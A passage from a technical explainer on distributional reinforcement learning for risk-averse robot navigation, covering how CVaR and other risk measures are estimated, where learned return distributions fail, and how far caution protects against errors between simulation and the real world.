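Suppose a robot reaches a junction with two routes. The quiet one always returns 30, and the crowded one returns 20 or 40 with equal probability. Their averages are equal, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the robot's choice. Switching from the quiet route to the crowded one leaves the average at 30 but changes the distribution from a single value to an even split. Bellemare and colleagues constructed a two-state example in which this switching never stops. If only one policy is optimal, the distribution eventually settles, but a single update can still make it much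 worse before then.

Part of the estimated distribution of outcomes can fail to converge. This matters more for a cautious robot than for an Atari program, because the robot's choices depend on that part. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues left open whether the convergence results extend to policies that weight some quantiles more than others. One practical response is to freeze the finished policy and train a new critic on it, so that at least the policy doesn't change while the critic learns.

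### What the learned spread contains

Most of the spread should come from chance events in the training simulator, such as whether the person behind the door steps out. If simulated people step out on one run in ten, the learned distribution will reflect that rate, even if people in the real building step out on one run in three.

The spread of returns also reflects hidden properties that the simulator draws at random. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) varied the friction and mass of simulated walking robots by up to 20 percent per episode but left both out of the observation. The critic gets the same readings on a slippery floor and a dry one, but the returns differ, so its distribution has to cover both. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang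 and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for boats, which can get similar observations in very different currents.

Domain randomization makes some uncertainty about the robot look like randomness in the outcomes. This helps, but the learned probabilities are averages over all the simulated floors, so they understate the danger on an icy floor and overstate it on a dry one, unless a memory layer lets the critic distinguish between them.

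Some of the spread in a learned distribution comes from sources other than randomness in the environment. Bellemare and colleagues found wide distributions even in fully deterministic Atari games, and listed changes in the policy during training and approximation errors among the causes.

The learned distribution omits situations that never occurred in training. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues state that it describes the randomness of returns but not uncertainty about the estimate itself. Schubert and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid world, where an agent had to cross a gap in a field of lava while wind sometimes turned it. They computed the return distribution for a light south wind and ran the agent for 100 episodes at each of several CVaR levels. The agent never fell into the lava in the south wind, but in an equally light east wind it fell in on 34 to 49 percent of runs, depending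 on the CVaR level. The distribution contained no outcomes from an east wind, so giving more weight to its bad outcomes could not make the agent safe.

### Several critics for unfamiliar situations

A network can produce quantiles that are close together even for an input unlike everything in its training data. To detect such inputs, a team can train an *ensemble*, a group of critics that start from different random weights and often use different random samples of the stored steps. The training data constrain the critics' estimates to agree on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, where the estimates usually differ. The size of the disagreement is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

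For critics with equal weight, the two kinds of uncertainty add up:

total variance = average variance within each critic + variance between the critics' averages

Suppose five critics estimate average outcomes of 34, 35, 35, 35 and 36 at the office door, each with a standard deviation of about 15. All five estimates indicate that the outcome depends on chance. In an unfamiliar atrium, the same critics estimate averages of 4, 12, 25, 38 and 41, each with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation between these averages is about 14, so none of the estimates deserves much trust, even though the narrow spread of any one of them would make the atrium look safer than the door.

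Choi and colleagues mention earlier navigation work that predicted collision probabilities with several networks trained on resampled data, because a single network can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement between DSAC's two critics could also give a rough indication that an input is unfamiliar, but two estimates may easily agree by chance, and DSAC normally keeps only the lower one.

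An ensemble can respond only to what the robot observes. A glass door produces the same range readings as open floor, which is familiar from training, so the five critics will all predict a clear path. Critics with the same design and the same simulator can also make the same mistake, and their predictions may differ because of something harmless, such as an unusual arrangement of chairs.

Running five critics takes about five times as much computation as running one. Schubert and colleagues used a signal that needs less computation, *random network distillation*. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights, on the training states. The error between their outputs is small for states like those in training and tends to grow for new ones. This error measures only how new a state is and doesn't estimate how much the return might differ.

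### Errors in the tail

A cautious robot chooses actions based on the bad outcomes it predicts, but these are the hardest outcomes to learn because they are rare. If a robot has passed a certain door 200 times, with a 1 percent chance of collision each time, there is a 13 percent chance that its data include no collision there. As the policy improves, collisions become rarer, and more of the stored ones come from older policies that behaved differently.

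A coarse set of quantiles can miss a collision even with unlimited data. If the chance of hitting someone at the office door were 5 percent, all five quantiles from 10 to 90 percent would equal 40.3, so the learned distribution would omit the collision and its average would be about 2.5 points too high. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that this error in the average is at most D/(2K) for K evenly spaced quantiles and returns within a range of width D, or 4.95 points here. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is the 0.25 percent quantile, so the distribution would still omit a collision rarer than that. IQN can estimate a lower quantile, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on only a few examples.

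A network can also produce *crossing quantiles*. Because the loss treats each fraction separately, the network can output 6 for the 10 percent quantile and 4 for the 20 percent quantile, which is impossible in a true distribution. The average over the worst tenth can then be higher than the average over the worst fifth, so a more cautious setting makes the action look better. One remedy is a network that outputs the lowest quantile and the non-negative steps between successive quantiles, which keeps them in order but doesn't make them accurate. Cheng and colleagues list a non-crossing method among the main quantile algorithms.

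The whole estimated distribution can also shrink toward its average. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a chain of four states whose final reward comes from two bell curves centred on −2 and 2. IQN's estimate at the start of the chain was too narrow. One cause is that a finite set of quantiles for the next step doesn't contain enough information to calculate the same quantiles for the current step exactly, so errors build up from step to step. The other is the Huber loss, a common variant of the quantile loss that squares small errors to make training smoother. Squaring makes each estimate more like an average, which usually moves it closer to the middle of the distribution.

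Their correction adds a small amount to each target, depending on the quantile fraction τ. In its simplest form the amount is ε(2τ − 1), so the target for the 10 percent quantile falls by 0.8ε, the target for the 90 percent quantile rises by 0.8ε, and the median does not change. The additions cancel out over all fractions, so the spread widens but the average return stays the same. The formula comes from assuming that the target distribution may be wrong by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, and choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss. In their navigation tests, which used a related formula, ε fell from about 0.67 at the start of training to 0.05 at the end.

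Those tests put a simulated boat among 10 obstacles and 8 hidden vortices. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained each method five times and ran 500 episodes per trained policy. The "cautious" rows use a CVaR level that falls as the boat approaches an obstacle. The figures are percentages of runs, with standard deviations across the five trainings:

| Method | Reached goal | Collision | Ran out of time |
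|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67.2 ± 4.8 | 32.7 ± 4.8 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| IQN | 64.8 ± 22.7 | 21.9 ± 9.5 | 13.3 ± 29.5 |
| IQN, cautious | 71.0 ± 23.4 | 15.4 ± 6.1 | 13.5 ± 29.1 |
| Corrected IQN | 83.2 ± 1.2 | 16.5 ± 1.1 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Corrected IQN, cautious | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 14.2 ± 2.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |

The correction's clearest benefit is consistency across trainings. IQN's timeout figures would fit one failed training, whose boat ran out of time on about two thirds of its runs, and four others whose boats almost never did. The cautious versions' collision rates, 15.4 and 14.2 percent, are too close to tell apart with five trainings each. The correction widens every distribution by the same formula, whether the boat is in open water or next to a rock, so it cannot add a particular collision that the critic has missed.

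## How risk measures turn outcome distributions into cautious actions

A distributional critic predicts a distribution of returns for each action, but a robot needs a single number per action to rank them. A *risk measure* converts the distribution into that number. The average and the worst possible return are both risk measures, and Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, look for one between the two. A car with a good average return may still crash occasionally, and a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive.

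### A narrow gap and a detour

Suppose the office robot can either drive through a narrow gap or take a detour. The gap returns +10 nine times in ten and −20, for a crash, one time in ten. The detour always returns +6. The gap's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so a risk-neutral robot takes the gap.

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the α quantile of the return Z:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}

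For α up to 0.1, the gap's VaR is −20 and the robot takes the detour. For any higher α, the VaR is 10 and the robot takes the gap. At α = 0.2, the VaR would still be 10 even if a crash returned −20,000, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are.

CVaR does depend on them, because it averages all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

If α is at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of runs contains all the crashes, with probability 0.1, and successes make up the remaining α − 0.1. The gap's CVaR is therefore

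[0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10]/α = 10 − 3/α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst α fraction of outcomes. Suppose a robot can take a short route that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, or a detour that always returns 6. The short route's CVaR is 7 at α = 1, 6 at α = 0.75, −2 at α = 0.25, and −20 at α = 0.1 or below. A robot that maximizes CVaR therefore takes the detour once α falls below 0.75.

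### Distorting the quantile fractions

IQN estimates CVaR by drawing quantile fractions from 0 to α, which is the same as drawing each τ from 0 to 1 and multiplying it by α. At α = 0.25, every τ up to 0.4 becomes a fraction of 0.1 or less, where the return from taking the gap is −20. This raises the weight on the crash from 0.1 to 0.4, so the CVaR is again 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

A function that replaces τ in this way is a *distortion function*. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues also tried these two, where a negative η makes the robot cautious:

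Wang: τ becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η)

Power-law: τ becomes 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Wang's function gives some weight to every outcome, though very little to the best ones, whereas CVaR gives no weight to anything above the α quantile. At η = −1, the power-law measure is the expected return of the worse of two independent runs, and at η = −2, it is the expected return of the worst of three. The chance of at least one crash in two runs through the gap is 0.19, so at η = −1 the gap is worth 10 − 30 × 0.19 = 4.3.

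The *entropic* measure distorts the returns instead of the fractions:

Ent_θ(Z) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θZ)]

A positive θ makes the robot cautious. As θ approaches zero, the entropic risk measure approaches the average return (*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, 2026). The exponential in the measure gives worse returns more weight. At θ = 0.1, it multiplies the probability of a −20 return by e² (about 7.4) and that of a −40 return by e⁴ (about 55).

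These are the results for the gap:

| Measure | Emphasis | Value of the gap | Robot takes the detour if |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | A single quantile | 10 at α = 0.25 | α ≤ 0.1 |
| CVaR | The worst fraction α, equally | −2 at α = 0.25 | α < 0.75 |
| Wang | All outcomes, bad ones more | 1.1 at η = −0.75 | η < −0.17 |
| Power-law | The worst of several runs | 4.3 at η = −1 | η < −0.36 |
| Entropic | The size of the loss | −0.7 at θ = 0.1 | θ > 0.021 |

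Drawing the fractions at random also adds some noise. At α = 0.7, the gap's CVaR is 5.7, just below the detour's 6, but an estimate from 32 random fractions would come out above 6 about half the time. Evenly spaced fractions would avoid this noise.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues compared several of these settings on six Atari games. Cautious settings clearly raised the average score on two games, but CVaR at α = 0.1 lowered it on two others. They did not know why caution helped, but suggested that it may keep the player alive longer.

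### Coherent measures

Majumdar and Pavone ask what a sensible risk measure must satisfy. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. Four of their conditions define a *coherent* measure. In terms of returns, they are:

- If one action returns at least as much as another in every outcome, its value must be at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every return must add that amount to the value.
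- Multiplying every return by a positive number must multiply the value by the same number.
- The value of two returns added together must be at least the sum of their separate values, because one robot's success can offset another's failure.

A popular risk measure, the average cost plus its variance, breaks the first condition. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The measure gives 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so the robot would choose the second even though its cost is never lower than the first's.

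The entropic measure does not satisfy the scaling condition. At θ = 0.01, the gap has a value of 6.6 and the robot takes it. If a programmer multiplies every reward by ten to help training, the gap's value falls to −6.8 and the detour's rises to 60, so the robot takes the detour even though the building has not changed.

VaR violates the last condition. At α = 0.15, the VaR of the return from taking the gap is 10 for each of two robots. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is 0.19, which exceeds α, so the VaR of their combined return is −10, lower than the sum of their individual VaRs, which is 20.

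CVaR meets all four conditions for coherence. So do the Wang and power-law measures at their cautious settings, because they never give a better quantile more weight than a worse one. Every coherent measure equals the lowest average outcome over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR, the set includes probabilities up to 1/α times the original ones, which is how the crash probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4 at α = 0.25. Because CVaR takes these alternatives into account, researchers propose it as protection against an inaccurate simulator.

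### Raising the collision penalty instead

A designer could keep using the average and increase the collision penalty. If a crash returned −30 instead of −20, the gap's average would fall to 6, equal to the detour's. With only two possible outcomes, increasing the penalty is equivalent to using CVaR. For a gap with crash probability p, no greater than α, CVaR is 10 − 30p/α. At α = 0.75 this is 10 − 40p, which is also the average when a crash returns −30. To match α = 0.25, a crash would have to return −110.

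The methods differ when returns vary for reasons other than collisions. Suppose a crowded corridor has no collision risk and is equally likely to return 14, if it clears quickly, or 0, if the robot has to wait. The average return is 7, so a risk-neutral robot prefers the corridor to the detour regardless of the collision penalty. A robot that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.5 takes the detour, because the corridor's CVaR is 0. CVaR therefore makes the robot avoid slow runs as well as crashes, which may not be what the operator wanted.

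Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting penalties to produce caution can turn into "cost function hacking". However, one advantage of penalties over CVaR is that a plan with the best average from the start also has the best average from every point along the way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

### The worst runs and the worst steps

*Static* CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of whole runs, as seen from the start. *Dynamic* CVaR takes the worst fraction afresh at each step:

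D(s,a) = CVaR_α[R + γ max D(S′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The value D at the next step is already pessimistic, and each earlier step applies CVaR to it again.

The same α can produce very different amounts of caution in static and dynamic CVaR. Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to an undiscounted return. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is about 17.5 points below the average return, because good and bad steps partly cancel over a run. The dynamic CVaR subtracts about 1.75 points at every step, or 175 in total.

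When crashes are rare, dynamic CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. A robot with a 0.1 percent chance of crashing at each of 100 steps crashes on 9.5 percent of runs. At α = 0.1, static CVaR averages over the worst 10 percent of runs, so crashes get 95 percent of the weight. Dynamic CVaR applies α at each step, which raises the crash chance to 1 percent per step, so crashes get only 63 percent of the weight over the whole run.

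Static CVaR is easier to explain to an operator, but the best plan under it may require an action that would no longer be optimal if the robot replanned midway. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls such plans precommitment strategies. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a finance paper, cites a proof that static CVaR is equivalent to taking CVaR at each stage with an α that changes over time, but adds that the sequence of α values is hard to derive. Majumdar and Pavone recommend dynamic risk measures for sequential decisions, but concede that their values are harder to interpret.

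### What the usual rule optimises

At each step, most distributional methods choose the action with the highest CVaR under the critic's distribution of the remaining return, instead of doing either calculation. DSAC, which trained the office robot, adjusts its actor to maximize the same CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this greedy rule can fail to converge to the best policy under either static or dynamic CVaR.

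The proof consists of small counterexamples, one of which is given here with numbers filled in. A delivery robot has an even chance of finding the corridor clear, for a return of 10. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where it can wait for a lift that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, or take a slow ramp that always returns 1. At α = 0.4, CVaR is the average of the worst 40 percent of outcomes. At the junction this is 0 for the lift and 1 for the ramp, so the greedy robot takes the ramp. Over whole runs, the ramp policy returns 1 half the time and 10 otherwise, so its worst 40 percent of runs average 1. The lift policy returns 0 on a quarter of runs and 10 on the rest, so its worst 40 percent average (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 10)/0.4 = 3.75. The greedy rule therefore leads to the policy with the lower static CVaR.

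A variation of this example shows how the greedy rule can disagree with dynamic CVaR. Suppose the lift is the only option at the junction, but before setting off the robot can choose a different job that always returns 1. Under the greedy rule, the delivery is worth 3.75, so the robot chooses it. Dynamic CVaR values the junction at 0. The delivery is then an even split between 0 and 10, which has a CVaR of 0, so the other job is better.

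The loss can be large. In an example from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, an agent chooses twice between a certain −5 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the greedy agent refuses both gambles and ends with −10. Accepting both returns −20 on 1 percent of runs, 90 on 18 percent and 200 on the rest, so the worst tenth averages 79. (The paper prints 7.9, apparently because it left out the division by α.)

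### Lim and Malik's repair

The repair uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of {b − (1/α) E[(b − Z)₊]}

Here (b − Z)₊ is the *shortfall*, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold b, or zero if it doesn't. The best b is the α quantile. With b fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall.

At the start of a run, the program chooses the action with the highest CVaR and sets b to that action's α quantile. After each reward r, it changes b to (b − r)/γ, which is the return the robot still needs. It then chooses the action whose quantiles have the smallest average shortfall below b. During training, it stores b with each step and uses the same rule to choose the next action when computing the critic's targets.

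The robot's behaviour at the gap now depends on how the run has gone. If it still needs a return of 5, the expected shortfall is 2.5 for the gap and 0 for the detour, so it takes the detour. If it has fallen behind and needs 15, the expected shortfall is 8 for the gap and 9 for the detour, so it takes the gap. When every possible return is below what the robot needs, minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the average return. A robot having a bad run therefore becomes risk-neutral, which is correct for static CVaR but an odd way to want a robot to behave around people.

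The repair adds very little computation, just one stored number per step and a simple average. The other costs are harder to accept:

- The physical robot has to calculate its own rewards as it drives.
- Lim and Malik's guarantees cover only problems in which the best static policy is unique and depends on the current state alone. Even then, whether training converges to that policy from any starting estimate is an open question.
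- Stored thresholds go out of date as the policy improves.

Discounting causes a further problem on long runs. With γ = 0.99, repeated division by γ multiplies any difference by about 100 over 460 steps, or 69 seconds of the office robot's driving. If the robot's discounted rewards by then exceed the starting threshold by one point, the new threshold is about −100. The −10 penalty for a single collision is too small to bring the return below that threshold, so the expected shortfall can be zero both for an action that risks a crash and for one that doesn't. A designer would need a tie-breaking rule, such as the average return, or a discount factor closer to 1.

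Lim and Malik's repair had a higher CVaR than the greedy rule at every level they tested on a task with three decisions in a row, each between a reward averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a reward averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Among fixed policies, taking the riskier reward every time is best for α above about 0.63, because the noise partly cancels over three steps. The greedy rule switches to the safer reward at the last step once α falls below about 0.83. The repair also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options. On the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the greedy policies had a lower average and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral ones. This is weak evidence, but it shows that a policy trained to be cautious can have worse bad outcomes than a risk-neutral one.

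### Other ways to handle whole runs

A more general solution is to give the policy and the critic a running total of past rewards as an extra input. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, proved that distributional methods can then optimise static CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extended the approach to weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, including mixtures of CVaR and the mean. The critic must learn each action's outcomes for many different totals, so training needs more data or computation. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reuses each observed step to update a whole grid of totals, which is practical for a small table of states.

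Some earlier methods tracked the risk level instead, changing α according to how well the run was going. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why these methods can return the wrong policy. It also proves that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting α, and recommends training a separate policy for each risk level.

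Without discounting, the static and dynamic versions of the entropic risk measure agree for a deterministic policy with a fixed start, as *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) shows. The best policy from the start is then also best from every later state, according to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that entropic measures, with the average as their limit, are the only continuous risk measures that Bellman updates are guaranteed to optimise. Entropic measures also don't require a learned distribution, which weakens the argument that robots need distributional critics to be cautious.

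### What α tells an operator

α doesn't limit the crash rate, so setting α = 0.1 doesn't guarantee that the robot will crash on at most one run in ten. At α = 0.8, the gap's CVaR is 6.25, so the robot takes the gap and crashes on a tenth of its trips. At α = 0.7, it takes the detour and doesn't crash. If a moved cabinet then lowers the detour's return to 5, the robot goes back to the gap even at α = 0.7.

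With a very low α, CVaR can be the same for gaps with different crash rates. At α = 0.1, a gap with a 10 percent chance of a crash and one with a 90 percent chance both have a CVaR of −20, so a robot choosing between them by CVaR has no reason to prefer the safer one. Lowering α to 0.02 makes this worse, because all gaps with at least a 2 percent chance of a crash then have the same CVaR. Combining CVaR with some of the average return would give the two gaps different values.

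The crash rate also depends on how many gaps the robot meets in a day, which version of CVaR its program uses (static, dynamic or greedy), and whether the critic's probabilities are accurate for the building, so an operator who needs to know the rate has to measure it by counting collisions.

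## What risk aversion can and cannot do about simulator error

A cautious policy trained in simulation relies on the simulator's probabilities, which may be wrong for the real building. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that maximising CVaR still gives some protection against these errors. A policy's CVaR at level α is the lowest average return it can have if no run is more than 1/α times as likely in the building as in the simulator.

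The gap has a simulated crash rate of 0.1. At α = 0.5 that rate can at most double, to 0.2. The average return is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is the gap's CVaR. A robot with this α chooses as if crashes were twice as common as in simulation, so it takes the detour for a return of 6.

### A budget for the whole run

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Chow and colleagues imagine an adversary who multiplies each step's probability by some factor, where the product of the factors along any run is at most a budget η. The adversary can therefore make any run up to η times as likely, and the worst average outcome the adversary can cause is the CVaR at α = 1/η.

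Because the budget covers the whole run, the adversary can't use all of it on every event. Suppose the robot skids on 10 percent of runs, and someone is standing in its way after 10 percent of skids, so both happen on 1 percent of runs. With a budget of 2, the adversary can raise that to at most 2 percent. If it doubles the chance of a skid, it can't also raise the chance that someone is in the way. Dynamic CVaR has a fresh budget at every step, so the adversary could double both chances and raise the total to 4 percent. Chow and colleagues call that approach very conservative.

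### How much error a given α covers

If no run is more than 1/α times as likely on the robot as in simulation, and the rewards are the same, the robot's average return will be at least the CVaR at level α measured in simulation. This holds for any fixed policy, regardless of how it was trained. If simulated people step out on one run in ten but people in the building step out on one run in three, α has to be 0.3 or lower for the bound to apply.

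The guarantee is about the average return, so an operator who also wants the robot to be cautious in the real building needs a lower α. If the real crash rate in the gap is 0.2, a robot trained in simulation with α = 0.5 values the gap at 4, its true average return, and is in effect risk-neutral in this building. To get the caution that α = 0.5 would give with the correct crash rate, the designer has to train with α = 0.25, which is the 0.5 that offsets the simulator's error multiplied by the 0.5 that adds caution.

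Small errors also compound over a long run. If each step of a run is 1 percent more likely in the building than in simulation, the whole run is about 97 times as likely after 460 steps (69 seconds for the office robot). Covering that difference would take an α of about 0.01, and a critic has very few examples from which to learn the worst 1 percent of outcomes.

### Crashes that the simulator never produces

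Suppose the gap is a doorway with a glass door that is shut on one trip in ten. The simulator renders the glass as solid, so the simulated laser detects it and the robot takes another route, for a return of 7. When the door is open, the simulated return is 10. The doorway's CVaR is therefore at least 7 at every α, and the robot never chooses the detour.

In the building, the laser passes through the glass and the robot hits the door on one trip in ten. The true CVaR at α = 0.5 is 4, so the detour is better. But the simulated probability of this crash is zero, and multiplying zero by 1/α still gives zero. Godbout and Durand state the general rule that CVaR's reweighting affects only events with nonzero probability.

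Lowering α helps with events that the simulator makes too rare, but it can't add events that the simulator never produces. Many ordinary simulator errors are of the second kind, such as leaving out motor lag or keeping the floor's grip constant.

### Why caution can help anyway

An experiment by Chow and colleagues seems to contradict this. They planned routes for a simulated vehicle on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where 5 percent of moves went in a random direction. To imitate map errors, they then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and tested the routes on 20 altered maps, with 20 runs on each. The risk-neutral policy failed on more than 120 of the 400 runs, while the policy with α = 0.11 failed on 5.

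A collision in a cell that was free on the original map had zero probability in planning, so the reweighting result doesn't cover it. The likelier explanation is that the cautious policy kept its distance from obstacles because of the random moves, and this distance was also enough to avoid an obstacle one cell out of place. It presumably would not have been enough for an obstacle five cells out of place, or for a new one in the middle of the route.

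On successful runs, the cautious route had a discounted cost of 18.9, against 18.1 for the risk-neutral one. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 1 per move, these correspond to about 56 and 46 moves, so the vehicle drove roughly a fifth further to avoid most of the failures.

### An error in the planning algorithm

Chow and colleagues computed these routes with a dynamic program, which works out the best action for every state from the values of the states that can follow. Their method adjusts α during a run and stores a value for each combination of grid cell and risk level. They claimed that it finds the policy with the best static CVaR, and other researchers built on it for years. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the claim is false, no matter how finely the program divides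 the risk levels.

Their counterexample involves only one decision. In robot terms, half of all trips start in a clear corridor and return 10. The other half start at a junction, where the robot can wait, for a return of 0, or try a shortcut that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the average return over the worst half of trips. If the robot always waits, that average is 0. If it always takes the shortcut, 20 percent of all trips return −50, and the average is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program calculates 4.

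The mistake is that the program lets the robot choose its action after seeing w, the share of the weight that an adversary puts on trips that start at the junction. Waiting is worth 10(1 − w), which is above 4 if w is below 0.6. The shortcut is worth at least 90w − 50, which is above 4 if w is above 0.6. The adversary therefore can't push the value below 4. A physical robot has to commit to a policy before w is chosen, and neither of its policies is worth as much as 4. At w = 0.6 the program assigns the same value to waiting and the shortcut, so it may recommend the shortcut, whose true CVaR is −14.

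This error makes a policy look safer than it is, but it does not affect the link between CVaR and reweighted runs, because that link concerns a given policy and its proof doesn't use the dynamic program. The calculation is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the program's risk level. That covers a common use outdoors, since *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on planetary rovers, notes that software for field robots has used CVaR to choose paths instead of policies. Hau and colleagues add that the error doesn't affect methods that track the accumulated reward, and they give a corrected program for VaR. The failure counts on the altered maps also remain valid, because they are measurements, whether or not the policy was the best available.

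### Caution across many simulators

Domain randomization can give a nonzero probability to an event missing from the original simulator. If grip varies between simulated floors, some runs include the longer stopping distance on wax, and a low α can give those runs more weight. But the worst runs then include typical runs on slippery floors as well as unlucky runs on ordinary ones, and the two should be handled differently.

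Suppose the robot can choose between a busy gap and a sloping gap, and each causes a crash on 10 percent of simulated runs. In the busy gap, someone steps out on one run in ten, whatever the floor. In the sloping gap, the robot always skids into the wall on the slipperiest tenth of floors and never on the rest. The two gaps have the same return distribution over all runs, so they have the same CVaR at every α. But in a building with one type of floor, the busy gap causes a crash on one trip in ten, while the sloping gap causes one on every trip or none at all. To tell the gaps apart, a program has to average the returns on each simulated floor and then take the CVaR of those averages, which at α = 0.1 is 7 for the busy gap and −20 for the sloping one.

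*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) aims to maximise this kind of CVaR across simulators. In each training round, it samples 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the runs. With a single run per simulator, the method can't distinguish an unlucky run from a bad simulator, so it would treat the two gaps alike. This hardly matters for the walking robots in the paper, whose returns within one simulator varied mainly with the starting conditions, but it would matter for a robot among pedestrians.

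They trained a simulated one-legged hopper across a range of body masses, ground frictions, joint dampings and joint inertias, and then tested it on a grid of these settings. A return above about 2,500 means that the hopper moved forward for the whole run without falling. These are some of the returns:

| Training | Average | Median | 10 percent quantile | 5 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
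| One simulator | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the average. Training on the worst tenth of runs then lowered the average by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10 percent quantile, which brought it above the level for staying upright. Training on the worst half, a milder form of caution, made bad outcomes slightly worse than training on all runs did. Using a low ε from the start also made learning unstable, because the program discarded the good runs that it needed to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all runs for the first 100 rounds before lowering ε.

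By the same argument as for α, a setting of ε = 0.1 covers any kind of simulator that makes up at least a tenth of the training range. Combinations of bad parameter values are much rarer. If a building is in the worst tenth on four independent parameters, only one training simulator in 10,000 resembles it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a hopper policy with the body mass fixed at 6, varying only friction, damping and inertia, and then tested it at other masses. The policy worked across a wide range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had also varied the mass. Varying the other three parameters probably produced movements similar to those of a heavier or lighter body. Such variation does not prepare a policy for a missing effect that resembles nothing in the training range, like the rate limit on the litter boat's thrusters.

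Their other remedy was to shift the training range using data from the target. The method needed 5 runs on the target to find a policy that stayed upright when the initial range was far from the target's true mass and friction. However, the target was itself a simulator, and the method works poorly when the initial range gives the true values a very low probability. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply risk measures across simulators to problems with cost budgets, while As and colleagues penalize disagreement.

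### Walking robots with noisy motors

A more direct test is to train a cautious policy in one simulator and then test it there under disturbances. Singh, Zhang and Chen (*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) did this with three simulated walking robots. Their critic produces 51 sample returns for each action, and the actor learns to raise the average of the worst ones. They trained each policy five times without disturbances, then ran it for 1,000 episodes at each of four levels of Gaussian noise in the motor forces (0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the BipedalWalker robot).

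On BipedalWalker, all the cautious policies had higher returns than the risk-neutral one at every noise level. The best amount of caution depended on the robot. On HalfCheetah it was very slight, with the best policy trained on the worst 90 percent of returns, while on Walker2d the best policy had trained on the worst half. (Singh and colleagues label these levels by the fraction of returns left out, as 0.1 and 0.5.)

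The cautious policies also did best with no noise, so part of their advantage may have nothing to do with robustness. Caution may have helped training, as it did on some Atari games. It is also unclear what the critic's spread represented, since these simulators have almost no randomness once a run has begun. And noise that changes at every step partly cancels out, unlike the effects of a weak motor or a slippery floor. Singh and colleagues plot returns but do not count falls or test on a physical robot, so the experiment is only modest evidence that caution helps with transfer.

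### Distributionally robust training

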